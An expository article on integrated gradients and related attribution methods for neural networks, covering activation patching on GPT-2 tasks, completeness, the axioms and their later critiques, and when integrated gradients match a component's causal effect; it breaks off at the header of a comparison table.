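# Integrated Gradients and Integrated Hessians as Reference Methods for Attribution

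## What is attribution, and what is the exact effect of one component?

Attribution means giving each input or internal part of a neural network a number for its share in the network's output. The inputs are pixels for an image classifier and the words of the prompt for a language model, whose internal parts are the units that process those words to make a prediction. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, computes these numbers by adding up gradients along a path between two states of the network. Integrated Hessians, from 2021, applies the same operation twice to score pairs of inputs. Researchers now also compare other methods with these two in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. A researcher with access to the model can also apply a stricter standard by replacing one internal part and measuring the effect.

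### The network as a function

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. To get from the text to the logits, each layer of the model computes intermediate numbers, called activations, from earlier ones. To study one behaviour, researchers reduce the output to a single number, the metric M, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If they fix the prompt and the model's weights, M is a function of whichever activation they vary.

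A component is an internal part of the model whose activation we can replace, such as an attention head, an MLP neuron or a sparse feature. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. An MLP neuron is one unit in a layer that processes each token position separately. A sparse feature is a direction in activation space, found by a separately trained network so that only a few features are active on any one text. GPT-2 small, the model used in most of the experiments below, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Every layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

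Two kinds of derivative describe how M responds to an activation a. The gradient ∇M is the slope: the change in M per unit of change in each number that makes up a. The Hessian H contains the second derivatives and describes how the slope itself changes. It is a matrix, and the entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th slope as the j-th number moves. A Taylor expansion uses both to predict M at a distance δ from a:

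M(a+δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

For example, M(a) = a³ has slope 3 and second derivative 6 at a = 1. Over a step of δ = 0.1, M rises by 0.331: the gradient term gives 0.3, the Hessian term 0.03 and the remainder 0.001. Over a step of δ = 1, M rises by 7: the gradient term gives 3, the Hessian term 3 and the remainder 1. The gradient term accounts for about 91% of the change on the short step but only 43% on the long one, and replacing an activation is often a long step.

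### Activation patching on two prompts

The idea of replacing activations comes partly from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect runs through an intermediate variable. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediates. In their example, a model continued "The nurse said that" with "she" at 22.4% and "he" at 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these probabilities to 2.4% and 31.5%. One can then leave "nurse" in the prompt, set a single neuron to the value it takes for "man", and measure how much of the change in probabilities runs through that neuron. Unlike a patient, who cannot be observed both with and without a drug, the same network can be run on the same sentence under both conditions, so the comparison needs no control group or statistical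 adjustment.

The most common test case is indirect object identification, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). One example prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". M is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts of this type, GPT-2 small had a mean difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Changing only the second "John" to "Mary" makes Mary the giver, so the right answer becomes "John". This name-swapped prompt is the baseline, or reference input. Since it is a normal prompt of the same type with the roles exchanged, M should average about −3.56 on it, roughly 7 logits lower than on the original.

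Activation patching finds out how much of that swing one attention head produces on its own:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record M.
2. Run it on the baseline prompt and store the head's activation.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but overwrite the head's activation with the stored one. Let all later layers recompute, and record M.
4. Subtract the first M from the second.

Only the third and fourth steps need repeating for another head. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* ran the procedure in the opposite direction, restoring original activations to a run with the names swapped. It patched the whole residual stream at one layer and one token position at a time. In early layers, the information that decided between the names was at the second mention of the subject. Around layers 7 and 8, it moved to the last word of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

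The baseline strongly affects what such an experiment can find. The benchmark paper *MIB* (2025) even states that the alternative input largely defines the task. The name swap preserves all the information the model uses to predict that a name comes next, so a head that contributes only to that prediction scores near zero, even though the model could not answer without it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list several other changes to the same sentence. For example, reversing the order of the two names as well as swapping the subject changes the right answer but keeps its position fixed, which isolates the effect of its identity. Replacing all the names with three different ones removes the repetition the task depends on, so the experiment detects far more of the components involved.

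The measured effect also depends on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add to it roughly linearly, whereas a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) also recommends the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. The logit difference can mislead when the prompts are symmetric, because a patch that merely breaks the model's output pushes the two logits towards equality, which is halfway between the two runs.

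The other standard task, Greater-Than, comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. An example prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Here M is the total probability of the end years above 32 minus that of the rest. It ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts with varying nouns and years. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses the same score and counts a prompt as correct when it is positive, so chance accuracy is one half.

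The baseline prompt has "01" in place of "32", and patching works as before. If a component passes on the start year, giving it its "01" value makes it also favour end years between 02 and 32, which lowers M. Hanna and colleagues used a version of patching that limits each replacement to chosen routes through the network. They found that attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, where MLP layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years.

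Tokenization and the choice of baseline both affect how far Greater-Than results carry over. The task relies on GPT-2 splitting a year such as 1732 into "17" and "32". Llama-3-8B instead splits a year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, and *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports 0% accuracy for it, against 100% for GPT-2 small. The baseline can also vary between studies of the same task. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) put a random token at position 3 and used the log-probability of the correct next token as M. Position 3 is "lasted" or "from", depending on where one starts counting, so the start year doesn't change. Based on that description, their Greater-Than effects measure how components respond to a garbled sentence rather than to a different year.

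### The exact effect and its direction

Write a for a component's activation on the original prompt and a+δ for its activation on the baseline prompt. The exact effect of the component is

Δ = M(a+δ) − M(a)

The start point is a, the end point is a+δ, and the shift δ is always the end minus the start. The exact effect is measured in the same direction, so a negative effect means that the component was supporting the original answer. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) both use this direction. For a model with N components, the second paper writes the effect as F(vᵢ) − F(0), where component i receives its full shift and all the others receive none. Integrated gradients for inputs normally run from the baseline to the input, so there the baseline is the start point and δ is the input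 minus the baseline.

Nanda's opposite direction can change the size of the effect as well as its sign, because a real network is in a different state on each prompt, and the same component can matter in one state and not in the other. Only the sign would change for a single variable with everything else fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two parts that feed a third through a logical gate. If the output needs both parts (an AND gate), removing either one from the original run destroys the output, while restoring just one to the baseline run has no effect. If either part suffices (an OR gate), removing one from the original run has no effect, while restoring one to the baseline run brings back the whole output.

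Language models contain something like OR gates. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output only when the heads that usually do so are disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such compensation offset about 70% of the loss, so patching would reveal only 30% of what the original component contributed. An exact effect near zero therefore does not prove that a component contributed nothing. The effect is exact only for one replacement in one direction, and in that sense it can serve as the standard for estimates that take less computation.

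### From one pass per component to one pass for all

Each exact effect needs its own forward pass, meaning one run of the model from prompt to output. This is easy for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but the number of passes grows quickly with finer components, longer prompts and larger models, since a head or neuron at each token position counts separately. Kramár and colleagues put the number of neuron positions in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, at 2.7 billion for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. A reliable score also requires an average over many prompts, which multiplies the number of passes further.

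Attribution patching avoids this by keeping only the first Taylor term:

M(a+δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a)·δ

Attribution patching needs few passes because a single backward pass gives the gradient of M with respect to every activation in the network. The backward pass starts at M and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input, so it computes the gradients at all later layers on its way to an early one. One forward pass on the original prompt gives every a, and one on the baseline prompt gives every a+δ. To score each component, we then only have to multiply its gradient by its shift and sum over the entries. Nanda calculated the speed-up for every head at every position in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, on a 100-token prompt. Activation patching would take 120,000 forward passes and attribution patching the equivalent of about four, a 30,000-fold speed-up.

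The gradient accounts for later layers, since it measures how M changes when they all respond to a tiny change in a. But the formula assumes that this slope stays constant from a to a+δ, and it often changes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27) between linear and exact scores for the connections between components. Direction also matters more for the linear estimate than for the exact effect. In the a³ example, going from 1 to 2 changes M by 7 and going from 2 to 1 changes it by −7, but the linear estimates are 3 and −12 because each uses the slope at its own starting point.

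Nanda acknowledged these limits, presenting attribution patching as an "exploratory, hypothesis-generating technique, not a confirmatory technique". On the indirect-object task, it approximated the exact effects well for the outputs of single heads but badly for the residual stream as a whole. He intended it to rank all components with little compute, so that the top of the list could then be checked with activation patching. An unimportant component with a high score wastes only one check, but an important component with a low score is missed. Kramár and colleagues built their method around the same routine, measuring components exactly in order of their estimated effects. Missed components are therefore the serious problem, and the reason to want a better estimate than a single slope provides.

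### Effect, share and interaction

Much confusion about attribution comes from treating three different questions as one. The first is what happens if a single component changes and the rest of the network responds. The second is how to divide a total change in output among everything that changed. The third is how much of the change depends on two components together. In a linear network, the first two questions would have the same answer, and the answer to the third would always be zero. The two gates show how much the answers can differ in a nonlinear network.

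Let A and B both equal 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the baseline. The AND gate is M = A×B, and the OR gate is M = A + B − A×B. The interaction is the change in M when A and B change together, minus the changes in M when each changes alone.

| Gate | Replace A only | Replace B only | Replace both | Equal shares | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | −1 | −1 | −½ each | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | −1 | −½ each | −1 |

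The exact effects add up to −2 for the AND gate and to 0 for the OR gate, although removing both A and B lowers M by 1 in each case. Shares, unlike exact effects, must sum to the total change, and since A and B play identical roles, the natural division is half each. Integrated gradients give this result when A and B move together in a straight line from 1 to 0. But the shares are the same for both gates, so we cannot tell from them whether removing A alone would destroy the output or leave it unchanged.

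Zhang and Wang make the same distinction for language models. If one head changes and the heads not computed from it stay fixed, integrating the gradient recovers that head's exact effect. If all heads change together, the scores include the interactions between them and describe contributions to the joint change. The interactions come from the entries of the Hessian that link different components. For components i and j, the second-order contribution is δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which for the AND gate is (−1)×1×(−1) = +1, as in the table. A model with n components has on the order of n² such pairs, so measuring them all soon becomes impractical. Vig and colleagues found interactions in their gender-bias experiments, where some components amplified each other's effects while others worked more or less independently.

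## How do integrated gradients divide up a change in output?

A single slope can miss a change in output entirely. Take a network with one input and one ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1, then stays flat. Researchers call such a flat region saturated. As x moves from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the slope at x = 2 is 0, so multiplying it by the shift in x gives x a score of 0, although x caused the whole change. The slope at the baseline is 1, and multiplying that by the shift of 2 gives an estimate of 2, twice the real change.

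Integrated gradients use the average slope over the whole way instead. Here the slope is 1 on the first half of the way and 0 on the second half. With α as the fraction of the way covered, the score is

2 × ∫₀¹ f′(2α) dα = 2 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

which is exactly the change in output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this function to show what is wrong with plain gradients, and proposed integrated gradients as the remedy.

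### The formula and completeness

Let F be the output of a network with many inputs, x the input to explain and x′ the baseline. The score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The factor in front of the integral is the shift δᵢ, how far input i moves from its baseline value. The point x′ + α(x − x′) lies on the straight line from baseline to input, where every input has moved the same fraction α of its own shift. The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output at that point when only input i changes. The integral averages this slope over the line, and multiplying by δᵢ converts the average slope into an amount of output.

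The inputs move together along the path, so one input's score depends on the values of the others. For example, F = x₁x₂² rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). At fraction α of the way, both inputs equal α, so the slope is α² for x₁ and 2α² for x₂. These slopes average ⅓ and ⅔ over the path, and since each input changes by 1, the averages are also the scores.

The two scores add up to the whole change in output. This property, completeness, holds in general and follows from two rules of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + αδ) be the output at fraction α of the way. By the chain rule, g changes at a rate that sums the contributions of all the moving inputs:

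g′(α) = Σᵢ δᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of a rate of change is the total change:

F(x) − F(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σᵢ δᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ

Unlike the linear estimate of attribution patching, this result holds for shifts of any size.

In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at a limited number of points. With five evenly spaced points in the ReLU example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), two slopes are 1 and three are 0, so the score is 0.8 instead of 1. Because completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the two and adding points if they disagree. The two can match even when individual scores are inaccurate, since errors on different inputs can cancel.

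Completeness also lets us read the scores as portions of a prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. In a related network, several atoms of a molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours, which led the researchers to a design fault that kept the network from fully combining its information about atoms with its information about pairs. In a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, the scores showed that the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

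The derivation doesn't cover points where F has no slope, such as the kink of a ReLU. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that F is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that these assumptions don't guarantee completeness. Cantor's staircase rises continuously from 0 to 1 but has slope zero almost everywhere, so its integrated gradient would be 0 even though its output changes by 1. They proved completeness for functions that never change faster than some fixed rate, as long as the slopes exist at almost every point of the path.

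Common networks meet the condition on the rate of change, but the path can still run along a kink. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ and x₂ are equal at every point, so max(x₁, x₂) has no slope with respect to either input. Software returns a number anyway, usually by setting the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. As a result, x₂ gets the whole score if the network computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, but x₁ gets it if the network computes the same function as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁.

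### The axioms

Completeness alone can't justify the method, since giving the whole change to an arbitrary input would also satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle which division is right. A popular test alters the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the output drops, but the output may drop simply because the network never saw such damaged images in training. Another test measures how much of the score falls inside a box around the object, but the surroundings can be real evidence, like the leaf that integrated gradients also highlighted in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly. The researchers therefore argued from axioms, which are properties that any good method should have.

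| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If only one input differs from the baseline and the output changes, that input has a nonzero score | In the saturated ReLU example, x must not score 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input have the same scores | x₁ + x₁ and 2x₁ must give x₁ the same score |
| Linearity | The scores for aF + bG are a times the scores for F plus b times those for G | From (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁x₂ gives (½, ½) and x₁ gives (1, 0), so 2x₁x₂ + 3x₁ must give (4, 1) |
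| Dummy | An input that never affects the output scores 0 | For F = x₁², x₂ must score 0 |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable inputs with equal baseline values and equal final values have equal scores | For (x₁ + x₂)² from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each must score 2 if the scores are complete |

Integrated gradients satisfy all five conditions wherever the slopes exist. The slopes of F are the same however a network computes F, and the slope for an input that F ignores is zero everywhere. Linearity holds because derivatives and integrals are linear. Interchangeable inputs that start and end at equal values stay equal along the line, so their slopes are equal.

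Sensitivity follows from completeness and the shift factor together. If only one input differs from the baseline, the others have zero shift and score zero, so that input gets credit for the whole change in output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that completeness alone does not imply sensitivity for attribution methods in general, because a method could also credit inputs that did not change. A drawback of the shift factor is that, with a black baseline, every black pixel in a photograph of a blackbird scores zero.

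### Two networks, one function

Plain gradients violate sensitivity, as the saturated ReLU shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), two other methods that pass scores back from the output to the inputs, avoid this by taking one large step over the flat region. They violate implementation invariance instead. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrated this with two small networks:

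P(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

Q(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both networks return 0 when x₁ is below 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) otherwise, so they compute the same function. The output rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (3, 1). Along the straight line between these points, it stays at 0 until halfway, after which the slope is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Integrated gradients therefore give 3 × ½ = 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks.

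At each unit, DeepLIFT divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input, then multiplies these ratios back through the layers. In P, the input of the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, a ratio of ½. This gives the scores 1.5 and −0.5, the same as integrated gradients. In Q, the input and output of the outer ReLU both go from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1. But the inner unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) turns an input change of 3 into an output change of 2, a ratio of ⅔, so the scores are 3 × ⅔ = 2 and −1.

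The difference comes from where P and Q subtract the constant 1. P subtracts it at the point where the two inputs meet, so DeepLIFT divides the resulting reduction between both inputs. Q subtracts it from x₁ beforehand, so DeepLIFT assigns the whole reduction to x₁. LRP divides the output value among the units below in proportion to their contributions, and if constants receive nothing, it gives the same two pairs of scores as DeepLIFT.

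Sundararajan and colleagues say the failure occurs because the chain rule holds for slopes but generally not for finite ratios. The ratios do multiply correctly along a single chain of units, because the intermediate changes cancel, but not where several inputs meet at a nonlinear unit. Sarpong and Commey (2026) report in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that DeepLIFT's ratio rule converges to integrated gradients as the steps become small. In practice, training may end at either set of weights depending on where it starts, and the scores would then partly reflect that starting point.

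Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two older methods, fail more crudely on P. They block negative signals at a ReLU, so they give x₂ a score of zero for every input, even where the output falls steadily as x₂ rises.

### Other paths and shared costs

A straight line is not the only way from the baseline to the input. For any path γ(α) between the two, we can define the score of input i as

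∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(α) dα

where γᵢ′(α) is the speed at which input i moves. On a straight line this speed is constant and equals the shift, which is why it could stand outside the integral before. Sundararajan and colleagues call such methods path methods. All of them satisfy completeness, by the same derivation, but they divide the total differently.

Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with F = x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). If we draw the path in a square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The diagonal path gives each input a score of one half. A path that moves x₁ first and then x₂ runs along the bottom and right edges of the square, so the area under it is zero and x₂ gets the full score of 1. This function is an AND gate when the inputs are 0 or 1, and if the inputs move one at a time, the last one to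 move is given all the credit for their interaction.

Economists studied the same problem decades earlier, with F as the cost of a project and the inputs as the demands of its participants. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a rule that charges participants, for each unit they demand, the average marginal cost of that unit as all demands grow in proportion from zero. Suppose that supplying q units in total costs q³, and that two customers order 1 and 3 units. The total cost is 64, and the rule charges them 16 and 48, or 16 per unit. Integrated gradients apply the same rule to a network's output instead of a cost.

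To calculate the better-known Shapley value, from 1953, we raise each participant's demand from zero to its full amount, one participant at a time, and average the cost increases for each participant over all possible orders. The customer who wants 1 unit adds 1 to the cost when first and 37 when second, and so pays the average, 19. The other customer pays 45. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, applies Shapley values to the inputs of machine-learning models.

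Integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree most clearly on min(x₁, x₂). From (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line between these points, x₁ is smaller than x₂ everywhere after the start, so the slope for x₂ is zero and integrated gradients attribute the whole change to x₁. If the inputs move one at a time, the output stays at 0 until the second input moves, then rises to 1. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so it gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues found it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

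The choice matters more if we want to know what replacing an input would do. Resetting x₂ alone to its baseline of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, and so does resetting x₁ alone. x₂ therefore has an exact effect of −1 but an integrated gradient of 0. This shows that an input can score zero and still influence the output, although the dummy axiom ensures that any input with no influence scores zero.

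Sundararajan and colleagues also objected that Shapley values take a lot of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which can be changed one at a time in 10,000 factorial orders, and a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Sampling some of the orders reduces the work. Every order also passes through mixtures of input and baseline, such as a photograph with half of its pixels blacked out, that may be very unlike the training data. The straight line used by integrated gradients passes through dimmed copies of the photograph, which are not typical training images either.

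### The claim that only one method qualifies

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that integrated gradients are nearly the only method that satisfies the axioms. They argued that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and that integrated gradients are the only path method that preserves symmetry. They allowed one exception, since averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, can also satisfy all the axioms. Researchers later found counterexamples to both parts of the argument.

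The proof about symmetry starts from a path with a stretch on which x₁ is larger than x₂, and uses a function that behaves like their product on that stretch and is constant elsewhere. In a product, the slope for each input is the value of the other, so x₂ has the steeper slope and gets the larger score. The two inputs are interchangeable in this function, so the path violates symmetry by giving them different scores.

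Lerma and Lucas noticed that this argument works only if the two inputs start at equal values and end at equal values, because the axiom covers no other case. Everywhere else the path is free to bend. They constructed a path whose bend disappears whenever the values match, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave a simpler one:

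γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + δᵢ × t^(δᵢ²)

On this path, inputs that change by the same amount move together, while an input that changes less covers more of its distance early on. For x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, ½), the path gives 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂, whereas integrated gradients give 0.25 to each. Attribution along this path satisfies completeness and every axiom in the table.

Lerma and Lucas admitted that their own path was artificial and saw no reason to abandon the straight line without justification. Researchers do use bent paths, though, such as the one in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which adapts to the model to reduce noise. The paper includes a proof that such a path preserves symmetry if interchangeable inputs keep equal values along it. But because the path depends on the model, the scores for a sum of two models need not equal the sum of their scores, so the method generally does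 not satisfy linearity.

The claim about path methods relied on a theorem that Eric Friedman proved for cost sharing in 2004. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that it does not carry over to neural networks. In Friedman's setting, higher demand never lowers the cost and no participant pays a negative share. The output of a network can fall as an input rises, so attribution methods have to allow negative scores, and this lets in methods that the theorem had excluded. Their counterexample takes F = x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 0) by a detour:

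1. From (0, 0) to (0, 1), the output stays at 0 and neither input scores anything.
2. From (0, 1) to (1, 1), x₁ raises the output to 1 and scores 1.
3. From (1, 1) to (1, 0), x₂ lowers the output back to 0 and scores −1.

The scores 1 and −1 add up to the total change of zero, and the other three axioms also hold. But no monotone path, meaning one on which no input reverses direction, can produce these scores. Since x₂ starts and ends at 0, it would stay at 0 on such a path and score zero. It would also score zero under any average of monotone paths.

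Whether the detour refutes the claim depends on which paths a path method may use. The formal definition by Sundararajan and colleagues allows paths that double back, but their explanation and examples involve only monotone ones. If only monotone paths count, the claim is false. If all paths count, the detour is itself a path method and so is not a counterexample, but Friedman's theorem no longer supports the claim, which Lundstrom and colleagues left as an open conjecture. Paths that double back are also useful for studying internal neurons, whose activations may rise and then fall while the inputs move in a straight line.

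### Repairing the claim

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the part about path methods by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no input variable have a negative score if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. This rules out the detour, because x₁x₂ never falls while x₁ rises and x₂ stays at 0. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. These include Shapley values, so singling out integrated gradients requires further assumptions. In the journal version of their paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) prove four results that single out integrated gradients.

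| Candidates | Assumptions that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods with one monotone path | Symmetry, scale invariance |
| All methods that compare an input with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods that compare an input with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| The same, but for smooth functions only | Credit by exponent, continuity |

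Scale invariance means that the scores must not change when we convert an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjust the model to match. This excludes the bent path above, because its bend depends on the size of the shifts. If we stretch the second axis so that the end point (1, ½) becomes (1, 1), symmetry requires a straight path, and the path stays straight when we shrink the axis again.

The proportionality axiom requires scores to be proportional to the inputs when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. The charges of 16 and 48 satisfy this axiom, unlike the Shapley charges of 19 and 45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

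Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one function's slope in xᵢ is never greater than another function's slope in xⱼ, then xᵢ gets no more attribution per unit of shift than xⱼ. In the cost example, the two slopes are identical everywhere, so both customers must pay the same per unit, which again excludes the Shapley value. For ReLU networks, the theorem also requires either non-decreasing positivity or a version of the axiom that allows for kinks.

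When the baseline is zero, integrated gradients divide credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. If x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 2¹⁰¹ at (2, 2), x₁ gets 100/101 of the increase and x₂ gets 1/101. The Shapley value gives each input half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider equal shares naive, but they are not obviously so, since setting either input to zero makes the whole product zero. Continuity extends the exponent rule to other smooth functions by requiring that the scores for better and better Taylor approximations approach the score for the function itself.

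A supporter of Shapley values would therefore reject the deciding assumptions. Sarpong and Commey are right that no attribution method is free of assumptions, but they overstate their case when they object that each characterization fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The theorems that start from all baseline methods prove that the path is a straight line instead of assuming it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think it unlikely that a single best method exists, and point out that no cost-sharing rule can satisfy every desirable property.

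*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a different extra axiom for the activations inside a network. These activations form a vector, and many coordinate systems can describe it, none of them obviously the right one. Under the axiom, if we rotate the coordinates until the vector lies along a single axis, that axis should receive the whole score. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline meet this requirement because nothing moves along the other axes, and the post sketches a proof that no other method does. But the sketch starts from Friedman's theorem, so it has the gap that Lundstrom and colleagues found. Also assuming non-decreasing positivity would repair that step.

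In the comments on the post, one reader rejected completeness and doubted that any sensible method could achieve it. The reply was that scores without some fixed total hardly count as attributions. But the exact effects of single components are not complete either, as with the two gates, so a method that only has to rank components by those effects doesn't need to be complete.

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) starts by fixing a smooth path, before applying any axioms. The axioms then allow only one formula for that path, the path integral given above, but they leave the choice of path open. When the path is a straight line, the formula is integrated gradients.

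## When do integrated gradients equal a component's causal effect?

Integrated gradients equal the exact effect of a component when no other component moves independently of it. Suppose we run the model on the original prompt and overwrite one activation a with a + tδ, raising t from 0 to 1. The components downstream of it respond, as in activation patching, and all the others keep their original values. Let g(t) = M(a + tδ) be the metric at fraction t of this isolated path. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate

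g′(t) = ∇M(a + tδ)·δ

and integrating the rate over the whole path gives

∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ)·δ dt = g(1) − g(0) = M(a+δ) − M(a) = Δ

The left side is the component's integrated gradient, summed over all the numbers in its activation. The right side is the component's exact effect. The proof is the same as for completeness, except that a single replacement now causes the whole change in output.

The result requires slopes to exist along the path. Zhang and Wang note that the standard parts of a language model are smooth enough: the common activation functions GELU and SiLU, the softmax inside attention heads, and normalization layers as long as their inputs vary. The path doesn't have to be straight, since all path methods satisfy completeness. Bending it would change how the effect is divided among the numbers within one activation, but not the total.

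A program approximates this integral more closely when it uses more points. For M(a) = a³ between 1 and 2, where the exact effect is 7, attribution patching uses only the start point and gives 3. With evenly spaced points beginning at the start, two points give 4.875, five give 6.12, ten give 6.555 and a hundred give 6.955. Five points placed in the middle of their intervals give 6.99. Integrated gradients can serve as a reference for other estimates because, on an isolated path, the only error left is numerical and shrinks toward zero as points are added.

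For a single component, computing the integral takes more work than measuring the same effect directly with one forward pass that uses the replaced activation. Integrated gradients save computation only if many components share the same passes. But then the components' activations change together, so their scores no longer measure the effect of replacing each one separately.

### What changes on a joint path

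For the AND gate, f = x₁x₂, the slope with respect to each variable equals the value of the other. Along the straight joint path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), this slope rises steadily from 0 to 1, so integrated gradients give ½ to each variable.

Changing x₁ alone has an effect of 0 at the start point, where x₂ is 0, and an effect of 1 at the end point, where x₂ is 1. Isolated paths give the same two answers, because the slope for x₁ stays at 0 in the first case and at 1 in the second. An effect of ½ would require changing x₁ while holding x₂ at ½, a value x₂ doesn't have at the start point or the end point.

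The halves are shares of the total rise of 1, and they don't predict the effect of changing only one variable. For this simple product, each share happens to lie midway between the two single effects, but this isn't true in general. For x₁x₂², changing either variable alone also has an effect of 0 from the start and 1 at the end, yet the shares are ⅓ for x₁ and ⅔ for x₂.

A second-order Taylor expansion shows where the difference comes from. For component i in a layer where all components move together, the share is approximately

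∇ᵢM·δᵢ + ½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other components j. The first two terms approximate the exact effect of component i. The last term adds half of its interaction with every other component that moves. For the product, the exact effect from the start is 0 and half the interaction is ½. Zhang and Wang point out that such cross terms affect the total for a group of components, but not a ranking based on separate replacements. A score from a joint path contains them anyway, so it can change the ranking. It agrees with the exact effect only where the interactions vanish or happen to cancel.

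### The same product inside a network

Hidden activations normally change only because the inputs do, which adds a complication. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden activations, a₁ = x and a₂ = x², and that M = a₁a₂. As x goes from 0 to 1, both activations go from 0 to 1, and so does M. The product and the end points are the same, but the activations now follow a curve, since a₁ is ½ and a₂ is only ¼ when x is ½.

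Researchers have extended integrated gradients to hidden activations in several ways. Neuron conductance follows the curve that the activations trace as the input changes. A second approach overwrites a whole layer's activations and moves them in a straight line. EAP-IG, the usual choice for finding circuits, uses gradients computed along the curve but multiplies them by the straight-line shift in activations. The table compares these methods with isolated paths.

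| Version | What moves | What stays fixed | Score of a₁ | Score of a₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
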